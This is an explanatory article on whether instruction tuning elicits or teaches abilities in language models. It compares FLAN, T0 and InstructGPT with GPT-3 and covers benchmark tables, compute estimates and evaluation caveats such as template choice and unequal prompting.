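# Small instruction-tuned models that beat larger untuned language models

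## Base models, instruction tuning and the question of latent ability

Instruction tuning is a short further round of training that makes a language model, a program built to continue text, better at carrying out written requests. In 2021 and 2022, three projects tuned models in this or a similar way and compared them with GPT-3, a larger model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020 without such tuning. The full GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count is the usual measure of its size. Google's FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most of the tests in the comparison. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model from an open research collaboration, matched or beat GPT-3 on most tests. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3.

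The results did not show what the tuning had done. It may have given access to abilities that the models already had from their first training, or added new ones. The tests may also have put the untuned models at a disadvantage that had little to do with ability.

A base model is a language model that has been through only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In this stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After billions of such predictions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but pretraining does not label one passage as a request and the next as its answer.

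OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon and took pictures. GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

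GPT-3's output does not show whether the model could have explained the moon landing to a child. If a better prompt or a small change to the weights would have produced such an explanation, the ability was latent. Latent ability here means performance that a base model can produce with little added information. It is a matter of degree, because no exact threshold defines "little".

The easiest way to add information is through the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains a question or a description of the task, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples first, and the model's weights do not change. If the moon prompt had come after three or four requests with their explanations, the most likely continuation would have been another explanation.

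Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on pairs of an input and the desired output, traditionally thousands of pairs for a single task. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) defined instruction tuning as fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence. InstructGPT's training added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training moves the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. A held-out task is a type of task that researchers leave out of tuning and use only for testing.

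### GPT-3 as the yardstick

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and tested it without any fine-tuning. Their few-shot prompts usually contained 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as fit in the model's context window. How much the examples helped varied greatly from test to test.

| Test | Zero-shot | One example | Few-shot |
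|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a text) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

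The Romanian row is the most telling. Adding one translated sentence to the prompt almost doubled the score. The zero-shot prompt was also worded differently from the others, which may account for some of the jump, but neither a single example nor a change of wording could teach the model Romanian. Brown and colleagues say that GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining.

A more mundane obstacle on LAMBADA is that the prompt doesn't indicate that the answer is always a single word ending the sentence, so a base model spreads probability over longer continuations. Solved examples with a blank at the end fixed this, though a single example made results worse. Examples added almost nothing on HellaSwag, where the task is already to continue a text.

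Wei and colleagues suggest that models do badly on zero-shot prompts because the prompts do not resemble pretraining text. Brown and colleagues had already conceded that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", even for people. For example, someone told to make a table of world records for the 200 metres cannot know which columns to include.

A zero-shot score can fall below chance. The WiC benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences, so random guessing gets about half the answers right. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) noted that zero-shot GPT-3 scored 0.0 percent on WiC, but they could not identify why. With 32 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gained nearly 50 points but was still at chance, scoring 49.4 percent on the test set.

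Few-shot scores are also an imperfect measure of latent ability. Even with examples, GPT-3 stayed weak at comparing two sentences, including in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI test, it scored about 40 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right. They were also unsure how far few-shot prompting teaches the model a new task and how far it helps the model recognise one from pretraining, and they described a spectrum between the two. There is a similar dispute over whether tuning a model's weights teaches it new tasks or draws on what it learned in pretraining.

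### Size and training compute

A model with fewer parameters has not necessarily had less training. The usual estimate of training compute, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out, is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. For GPT-3, with the exact count of 174.6 billion parameters, the sum is

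6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues put that at usually less than a tenth of the total.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that parameters and tokens trade off directly for a fixed compute budget C. Brown and colleagues list two models that illustrate this. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model from another group, has 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens in training. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 has 2.65 billion parameters, more than seven times as many, and processed 300 billion tokens. The two took nearly the same compute to train, 4.3 × 10²¹ operations for RoBERTa-Large and 4.8 × 10²¹ for the GPT-3 model. "Smaller than GPT-3" therefore refers only to the number of parameters, N. This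 number matters to whoever pays to run the model, since the cost of each token of use grows with N, but it doesn't show how much text the model was trained on.

### Small specialists in 2020

Small models had outperformed GPT-3 on some tests before anyone instruction-tuned a small model. This surprised few people because those models had been trained for that kind of test.

Schick and Schütze used ALBERT, a model with 223 million parameters; GPT-3 has 785 times as many. ALBERT was pretrained to fill in missing words, so they rewrote each task as a sentence with a gap. A restaurant review might end in "It was ___", where the model could choose only "great" or "terrible". They fine-tuned copies of the model on 32 labelled examples per task, used those copies to label up to 20,000 more examples, and trained a final model on the result. It averaged 74.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language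 understanding, and a variant with repeated rounds of labelling reached 75.4. GPT-3, with 32 examples per task in its prompt, scored 71.8.

Thirty-two examples are very few for learning reading comprehension. On three of the tasks, Schick and Schütze compared the effects of gap sentences and labelled examples. The average score was 38.5 with gap sentences but no labelled examples, 43.0 with labelled examples but no gap sentences, and 66.6 with both. The extra unlabelled text did not cause the improvement, since the fine-tuned copies did slightly better as a group without that step. Most of what the model needed was probably already in its weights, and drawing on it required both a suitable question and a little training.

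On CB, a small NLI test, XLNet got 56.3 percent right with 32 examples in the prompt and 88.7 percent after training on the same examples. A few-shot prompt can therefore show much less than a model is capable of, at least when the model is of modest size.

The other precedent was UnifiedQA, a question-answering system. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) built it by fine-tuning T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on eight datasets in four formats: copying an answer from a passage, writing a free-form answer, multiple choice, and yes or no. Brown and colleagues report that it beat few-shot GPT-3 by 27 points on the hard part of the ARC science questions and by 22 on the easy part. However, ARC was among its training sets, and these scores come from a version that was tuned further on ARC and given retrieved passages.

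*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) provides a fairer comparison. Its multiple-choice test covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with questions that students collected from free online sources such as practice material for existing exams. UnifiedQA got 48.9 percent right, while GPT-3 got 43.9 percent with examples and about 37.7 percent without. Guessing would get 25 percent. UnifiedQA had not trained on these questions, but it had trained on the multiple-choice format, and format matters a great deal. When Khashabi and colleagues removed BoolQ, the only yes/no dataset, from the training mixture, the score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3, while the scores on the other datasets barely changed. Answering yes or no at random would score about 50, so the model was most likely giving some other kind of answer, and it may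 have understood the passages as well as before.

### The claim about tasks left out of training

FLAN and T0 went further than UnifiedQA by testing models on types of task left out of the tuning. In the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) distinguish generalisation to held-out datasets, where they place UnifiedQA, from generalisation to held-out tasks, which they wanted to show. Wei and colleagues adopted a similarly strict rule for FLAN. They grouped their datasets into clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. To test NLI, they tuned a model only on other types of task. A good score could then not come from practice at NLI itself, but it could still draw on skills practised in other tasks, and Sanh and colleagues admit that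 the division of language work into tasks is fuzzy.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tested whether people liked InstructGPT's answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. They concluded that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

On the elicitation view, tuning gives access to abilities the model already gained in pretraining. OpenAI offered this as one way to think about InstructGPT, saying that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 had but that were hard to reach by prompting. It argued that tuning could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. The argument is suggestive, but 2 percent of 300 billion tokens is still 6 billion, enough to teach a model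 a good deal.

If instruction tuning works by eliciting abilities the base model already has, it should raise zero-shot scores sharply, because base models most often fail to attempt the task in the zero-shot setting. The tuned model should gain little over the base model's few-shot score, since a few examples already elicit much of the same ability. A small amount of tuning data should be enough. Testing these predictions requires comparing the tuned model with its own base model. FLAN and T0 did not start from GPT-3, so their better results could reflect different pretraining.

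Tuning may teach the base model abilities that it lacked. Sanh and colleagues describe their method as explicit multitask learning and contrast it with the implicit multitask learning in pretraining. But they doubt that the learning in pretraining is always so implicit, since a webpage of trivia questions and answers is already training data for question answering. Tuning would then continue pretraining with a higher concentration of such examples.

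If instruction tuning teaches new abilities, the tuned model should beat the base model's few-shot score, and its gains should grow as the tuning covers more tasks. The few-shot comparison is the better test. Growth alone would not rule out elicitation, because tuning on more tasks might also make the model use its existing abilities more reliably. Even a clear win over the few-shot score needs careful interpretation, since examples in the prompt failed to bring out much that XLNet's weights held.

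The gap between the models may come largely from unequal testing. The tuned model gets instructions like those it trained on, perhaps with a list of permitted answers, while the base model gets a bare question and loses marks for continuing it in the wrong form. GPT-3's score of zero on WiC is an extreme case. If so, the gap should close when both models get the same solved examples and scoring rules, and each gets wording that suits it.

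The elicitation and unequal measurement explanations both predict that a base model given good examples will come close to a tuned one. They differ on whether a gap should remain. If the gap comes entirely from the test, it should disappear once both models get equal help. If tuning elicits latent ability, the tuned model may keep an advantage on tasks where no practical prompt draws that ability out. Equal help is hard to define, because XLNet scored over 30 points higher on CB when it was trained on 32 examples than when it was given the same examples in a prompt.

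## FLAN: a 137-billion-parameter model tuned on 62 datasets

FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) is an instruction-tuned version of LaMDA-PT, the pretrained model behind Google's LaMDA dialogue systems. Wei and colleagues tested the model before and after instruction tuning and compared the results with GPT-3's published scores. The comparison with LaMDA-PT is more informative than the one with GPT-3, because LaMDA-PT and FLAN share the same pretraining.

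### From datasets to instructions

Wei and colleagues reused 62 public datasets because writing a large collection of instruction tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. They sorted the datasets by task type into twelve clusters, including NLI, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis, translation, summarisation and closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer without a passage to consult.

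For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten templates, short plain-language descriptions of the task with gaps for the data. A template for film reviews might ask whether a review is positive or negative. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a negative review. During tuning, each example appeared in a randomly chosen template. Google's later Flan 2022 collection also used reversal, which *The Flan Collection* calls "input inversion".

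The datasets differed enormously in size. Some translation sets had more than ten million examples, while CB, the small NLI test, had 250. Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 examples from any dataset and drew from dataset i with probability

p(i) = min(n(i), 3000) / Σ min(n(j), 3000)

where n(i) is its number of examples and the sum runs over all the datasets in the mixture. Examples beyond the first 3,000 add no weight. CB therefore came up one-twelfth as often as the largest datasets, and without the cap it would hardly have come up at all.

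The researchers tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT for each held-out cluster of tasks, so "FLAN" refers to several models. When two clusters were closely related, they left both out of the tuning. For example, they excluded paraphrase detection along with natural language inference (NLI), because two sentences that paraphrase each other also follow from each other.

Reading comprehension stayed in the training data, though, and it is similar to NLI. It includes BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage. The example BoolQ prompt in the appendix puts "Can we conclude that" before the question, and the NLI prompts there use almost the same words. The model that Wei and colleagues tested on NLI had probably been trained on something very similar.

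For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the usual method, rank classification, picks the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability. This can go wrong when an answer can be phrased in many ways. A model that favours "yes" may spread its probability over "correct", "that's right" and similar phrases, leaving too little for "yes" itself. To address this, Wei and colleagues also ended the prompts for these tasks with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, to show the model which words to choose from.

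### The amount of tuning, and FLAN's size beside GPT-3's

Each copy went through 30,000 steps of tuning, with 8,192 tokens per step:

30,000 × 8,192 ≈ 246 million tokens.

The pretraining corpus contained 2.49 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times as many as tuning used. Bosma and Wei (2021) called tuning "the metaphorical dessert to the main course of pretraining" in *Introducing FLAN*, the post that announced the model.

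The size of the corpus somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because LaMDA-PT almost certainly did not process all of it. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, put the pretraining compute at 3.55 × 10²³ operations. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, one pass through the whole corpus would have taken

6 × (137 × 10⁹) × (2.49 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁴ operations,

nearly six times as many. Their figure corresponds to about 430 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives higher numbers for the same size of LaMDA, 674 billion tokens and 5.54 × 10²³ operations. Depending on which is right, the tuning tokens came to between 0.04 and 0.06 percent of those in pretraining.

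That is a tiny share, but 246 million tokens is still the length of nearly two thousand novels, all of it labelled tasks.

FLAN is a poor example of a small model beating a large one. It has 137 billion parameters, only 22 percent fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Its pretraining also took more compute than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations, by 13 percent according to the estimate from Thoppilan and colleagues and by 76 percent according to the other estimate.

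Wei and colleagues expected LaMDA-PT to do slightly worse than GPT-3 because its training data was less clean and included dialogue and computer code. Despite the extra compute, zero-shot LaMDA-PT scores below zero-shot GPT-3 on 19 of the 25 datasets compared in their appendix. Stronger pretraining therefore can't explain FLAN's advantage over GPT-3.

### Results against GPT-3

Wei and colleagues scored FLAN in two ways. One score is the average over all the templates for a dataset. The other is the test score of the single template that did best on a development set, a batch of labelled examples kept apart from the test. With the best templates, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of the 25 datasets. (The abstract has 19. The twentieth came when they retested TriviaQA on the same questions that GPT-3 had answered.)

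"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" reports that FLAN beats few-shot GPT-3 on 10 datasets. The scores in its appendix give 10 wins using FLAN's average over templates and 12 using its best template.

Choosing a template in this way stretches the meaning of "zero-shot", since the development sets usually contained 200 labelled examples. It made the most difference on CB, where FLAN averaged 64.1 but scored 83.9 with the best template. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 82.1 on CB, which has only 56 test examples, so FLAN's win amounts to one more correct answer.

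The table gives FLAN's average score over templates, which is fairer to compare with LaMDA-PT's score because nobody adapted prompts to LaMDA-PT. Using FLAN's best template instead would raise its scores on these five tests by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

| Test | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | LaMDA-PT few-shot | FLAN zero-shot | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, third round (NLI) | 39.3 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
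| OpenBookQA (science, multiple choice) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 19.9 | 39.5 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a text) | 57.0 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

Some test questions may have appeared in FLAN's pretraining data, which was larger than GPT-3's. Wei and colleagues removed every test example that shared a run of about 13 words with that data, rescored FLAN on the rest, and found that its scores did not generally fall. Such overlap could not explain a gap between FLAN and LaMDA-PT, because both were pretrained on the same text. Ouyang and colleagues later tuned GPT-3 itself on FLAN's data, which removed the difference in pretraining from the comparison with GPT-3.

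### Results against the base model

The Romanian row is a clear case of elicitation. LaMDA-PT's score rose from 9.7 to 37.5 with five solved examples, and to 36.8 with tuning on 246 million tokens. The Natural Questions results are similar, with the examples again helping slightly more than the tuning. LaMDA-PT could already translate and recall facts, and either the examples or the tuning was enough to make it do so.

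On ANLI and OpenBookQA, however, FLAN scores well above any few-shot result from LaMDA-PT, its base model. Zero-shot FLAN beats few-shot LaMDA-PT on 17 of all 25 datasets using its average score across templates, and on 19 using its best template.

Averaging the appendix scores within each of four clusters (NLI, reading comprehension, closed-book questions and translation) and then across the clusters gives 38.5 for zero-shot LaMDA-PT, 48.4 for few-shot LaMDA-PT and 55.2 for FLAN. Giving LaMDA-PT a few examples therefore produces about three-fifths of the improvement that tuning does. Most of the remaining gap is in NLI, where few-shot LaMDA-PT scores 44.5 and FLAN 56.2, and in reading comprehension, where they score 63.4 and 77.4. In translation, few-shot LaMDA-PT does at least as well as FLAN.

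The few-shot scores almost certainly understate what LaMDA-PT could do, so the remaining two-fifths is weaker evidence than it seems that tuning taught the model something. LaMDA-PT's prompts had room for only 1,024 tokens, so it got ten examples at most, while GPT-3 got up to 100. Wei and colleagues also used prompts that Brown and colleagues had developed for GPT-3, without trying to improve them for LaMDA-PT. On some tests, LaMDA-PT scored lower with examples than without them. Its score on CB fell from 42.9 to 34.4, about what guessing would get, and its score on WSC273, a test of what a pronoun refers to, fell from 81.0 to 61.5.

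FLAN's prompt listed all four candidate answers, which may account for part of the gap on OpenBookQA. Rank classification scores each candidate separately, and the prompt does not have to mention the others. People, at least, find it easier to choose between four visible answers than to judge them one at a time.

LaMDA-PT would not have done better with the same prompts as FLAN. Wei and colleagues tried this and report scores near zero on most tasks that require the model to write text. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, LaMDA-PT continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Tuning fixed this kind of failure, though not completely. When asked to answer a question in Danish, FLAN translated the question into Danish instead. It also failed to return the second word of a sentence when asked.

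In one comparison, both models were given solved examples. The researchers tuned another version of FLAN with up to 16 examples in each prompt and tested it with examples too. This version led few-shot LaMDA-PT by only 0.7 points on Romanian and 0.6 on HellaSwag, but by 5.1 on Natural Questions and 26.6 on OpenBookQA. If unequal testing explained FLAN's entire lead, all of these gaps should have closed. The largest did not, although the models still differed there in whether they were given the list of answer options.

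### Prompt tuning as a stronger test

Prompt tuning can get better results from a base model than written examples can. It places a few trainable vectors before the input's word vectors and adjusts them on labelled data while the model's weights stay fixed. Wei and colleagues used ten vectors. Based on the dimensions Thoppilan and colleagues give, each vector has 8,192 numbers, so tuning adjusted about 82,000 numbers, compared with the model's 137 billion fixed weights.

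They applied the method to LaMDA-PT and FLAN on the eight SuperGLUE tests, again excluding each test's cluster from FLAN's tuning. With 32 labelled examples per test, LaMDA-PT averages 63.8 and FLAN 78.1. With the full training sets, LaMDA-PT averages 79.2 and FLAN 87.4.

The 32-example result is weak evidence about latent ability, because the method worked badly on LaMDA-PT with so little data. On RTE, an NLI test, it scored 52.4, far below the 73.3 LaMDA-PT had reached with an ordinary zero-shot prompt. The results with the full training sets are more informative. LaMDA-PT reached 82.0 on RTE and 87.5 on CB, where zero-shot FLAN had averaged 78.3 and 64.1. This comparison favors LaMDA-PT, because the ten vectors were learned from examples of the task being tested, which FLAN never saw. Still, it shows that LaMDA-PT's frozen weights could support most of FLAN's performance on these two tests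 with very little added.

WiC, the word-sense test that GPT-3 had failed, is the exception. After training on the full dataset, LaMDA-PT scored 54.9, not far above chance, and FLAN scored 74.0. Tuning on other tasks either taught the model something about comparing word senses or made accessible an existing ability that training ten vectors could not bring out in the base model. These scores are consistent with both explanations, but WiC is the paper's best evidence for the view that tuning teaches new abilities.

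### Tasks already phrased as text completion

Seven of the 25 datasets test common sense or the reference of pronouns, mostly by asking for the best continuation of a text, a task a base model already does. Averaged over templates, FLAN's scores beat zero-shot LaMDA-PT's on only three of the seven: COPA, PIQA and StoryCloze. The gains on COPA and PIQA were a negligible 0.6 points each.

The score on StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a four-sentence story, rose from 79.5 to 92.2. The list of options may have contributed to this gain too. Wei and colleagues found that listing the options lowered FLAN's scores on five of the seven tests, so they left the list out for those five but kept it for StoryCloze.

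On ReCoRD, however, where the model must fill in the missing name in a news story, LaMDA-PT scored 87.8 and FLAN scored 67.8. Tuning evidently made the model worse at this kind of completion.

Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning helps little when the task is clear without instructions. The elicitation and unequal-testing explanations both predict this, since a base model that already attempts the task has little to gain. If tuning had broadly improved the model's grasp of language, these scores should have risen too.

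### More clusters, more wordings, larger models

To test whether variety in the tuning data matters, Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters (NLI, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning) and added seven others to the tuning step by step. The average score on the held-out clusters kept rising as they added clusters, and had not levelled off by the seventh. Google later took this much further by tuning several other models on 1,836 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*.

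The growth fits the teaching view but doesn't rule out elicitation. In a second experiment with the seven clusters fixed, going from one dataset per cluster to four improved the held-out scores by almost 10 percent on average. Going from one template per dataset to ten made almost no difference, and none when each cluster had four datasets.

Ten templates worked no better than one, which surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten to stop the model from fixing on one wording. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning mainly gets a model used to how instructions are phrased, because more phrasings should then have helped. Tuning on a wider range of material did help.

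Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on smaller versions of LaMDA-PT and found that its effect depended on model size. Tuning improved scores on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 8 billion and below. Bosma and Wei suggest that the small models may not have had enough parameters to perform so many tasks. If so, the tuning tasks took up capacity that the models had been using for other things.

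Instruction tuning may also help a small base model less because the model has fewer abilities to elicit. This would explain why tuning doesn't improve the model, but a drop in performance needs another cause, such as the crowding that Bosma and Wei describe.

Instruction tuning can help small models, although FLAN alone would suggest otherwise. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports gains on held-out tasks in T0, a model about 16 times smaller than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues themselves cite a 140-million-parameter model that improved on unseen tasks after tuning on instructions with solved examples. The threshold at 8 billion parameters probably reflects LaMDA-PT and this tuning recipe more than a general limit of small models.

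In the same experiment, the untuned LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on reading comprehension and sentiment analysis fell as the model got larger. Wei and colleagues point to a similar pattern in GPT-3, whose zero-shot scores on two reading tests, BoolQ and DROP, fell between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The larger models probably understood the passages at least as well as the smaller ones but had artificially low zero-shot scores, which would make the gain from tuning look larger.

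### Tuning without the instructions

FLAN's tuning gave the model practice both on many tasks and at following instructions. To separate the effects of the two, Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT on the same data without the instructions. They trained one model on only the inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by a French one. For another, they put a label before each input naming the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The scores are averages over the datasets in each held-out cluster.

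| Tuned on | Tested on | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset names | Task and dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

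The model tuned on inputs without instructions did about as well as untuned LaMDA-PT, which averages 38.5 on the same clusters with GPT-3's prompts. Tuning on the tasks alone seems not to have helped, and Wei and colleagues took the results as evidence that the instructions were essential.

However, the models in the second and third rows of the table were tuned without instructions but tested with them, while FLAN was tested in the format it had trained on. The other models' low scores may partly reflect the unfamiliar format, and so understate what they learned from the tasks. The same unequal treatment makes it hard to compare base models with tuned ones.

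Only the last row avoids the mismatch, because its test prompts used names as well. That model still scored 8.2 points below FLAN. It was ahead on NLI, but largely because it scored 83.9 on CB, which has only 56 test examples. The comparison is still uneven, because a held-out task's name gave the model less information than a full sentence would have. A model that has never seen the label "NLI" attached to an example can do little with it, whereas a question about whether one sentence follows from another states the task. Part of the 8.2-point gap may therefore come from clearer prompts at test time, and part from what the instructions contributed during tuning. Later experiments that changed the wording of instructions while keeping more of the setup the same were better suited to separating these effects.

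## T0: an 11-billion-parameter model against GPT-3

T0 is a much clearer case than FLAN of a small model beating a large one, because it has about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters. It came out of BigScience, a year-long open research project with some 600 participants. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types left out of its tuning. Its base model scored close to chance on nearly all 11, so T0 is the hardest of the three results to explain as elicitation.

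### The base model

T0 starts from T5, the Google model that UnifiedQA also used. T5 has an encoder that processes the whole input, where each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, and a decoder that then writes the output. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT have only a decoder, which processes everything from left to right.

T5 was also pretrained differently from GPT-3. Its developers removed short runs of tokens, about 15 percent of the total, from web text and trained the model to fill them in. A model trained only this way is bad at continuing text, so Sanh and colleagues used T5+LM, a version that other researchers had trained further on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text continuation.

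T5+LM was still poor at continuing text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, it got 6.2 percent right, while the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got 72.5 percent. Some of that gap may come from GPT-3's pretraining data, which contained many of the test passages.

### One model, four held-out tasks

Sanh and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task, mostly by format, and held out four: NLI, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They held out NLI partly because people find it intuitive without training, and sentence completion because it may be too similar to NLI.

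The researchers tested a single T0 model on all four held-out tasks, whereas FLAN was a set of models. They also excluded every dataset in GPT-3's evaluation from T0's tuning, which left 39 datasets. They trained two variants, T0+ and T0++, on 49 and 55 datasets.

T0's training and test tasks were less strictly separated than FLAN's in one respect. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase detection from training when they tested NLI, while T0 trained on three paraphrase datasets. Sanh and colleagues defend this on the grounds that two paraphrases must each follow from the other, while an NLI conclusion only has to follow from its premise. One of them checked two NLI datasets by hand and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. They concede that some of the question-answering datasets may contain questions that amount to NLI or coreference.

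Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions responded to an open call and wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. T0 used part of this collection. Each prompt had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, and the organisers encouraged variety. One prompt for detecting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

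T0 was also tuned on far more tokens than FLAN. The T0 paper's appendix lists 250 billion tokens and 270 hours for all the training runs together, and 27 hours for one run of T0, so that run probably used about 25 billion tokens. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) followed T0's recipe and used 13 billion. These figures are 1 to 2.5 percent of the tokens used to pretrain T5+LM, and 50 to 100 times the 246 million used to tune each FLAN model.

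### From an NLI example to a score

An NLI dataset stores each example as a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The premise "the library closes at noon on Fridays" might be paired with the hypothesis "the library is open on Friday evenings" and labeled "contradiction". One T0 template turns this pair into the question "If the library closes at noon on Fridays is true, is it also true that the library is open on Friday evenings?" It also turns the three possible labels into "yes" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "maybe" (it neither follows from nor contradicts the premise) and "no" (it contradicts the premise).

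T0 then goes through rank classification, the method described for FLAN:

prediction = the answer a in {yes, maybe, no} with the highest log p(a | prompt)

If T0 gives "no" a probability of 0.4, "maybe" 0.2 and "yes" 0.1, the prediction is "no", which is correct. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of all other outputs, which are ignored.

Each template's score is the share of correct predictions over the whole dataset. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score across all templates. They never picked a prompt by its results on a held-out task, whereas Wei and colleagues did so for FLAN's best-template scores. They also chose which saved version of the model to test using only its scores on the training tasks.

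### Results on the 11 datasets

The table sets the median scores of T5+LM and T0, and of a 3-billion-parameter T0, beside GPT-3's published scores.

| Dataset | Chance | T5+LM (11B) | T0 (3B) | T0 (11B) | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first round (NLI) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| ANLI, second round (NLI) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
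| ANLI, third round (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| CB (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| RTE (NLI) | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 63.5 | 72.9 |
| COPA (completion) | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| WSC (coreference) | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 75.0 |
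| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 49.4 |

Of the nine datasets counted in T0's favor, it beat GPT-3 on seven and nearly tied on two, trailing by a fraction of a point on COPA and one point on WSC. One of the seven wins was on WiC, where GPT-3 had an anomalous score of zero. T0's strongest results were in NLI, where it beat GPT-3 on all five datasets, while T5+LM beat GPT-3 on none.

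Few-shot GPT-3 is a stronger baseline, but zero-shot T0 still beats it on six of the 11 datasets, including all three rounds of ANLI. T0's advantage therefore doesn't come only from GPT-3 lacking examples of the task.

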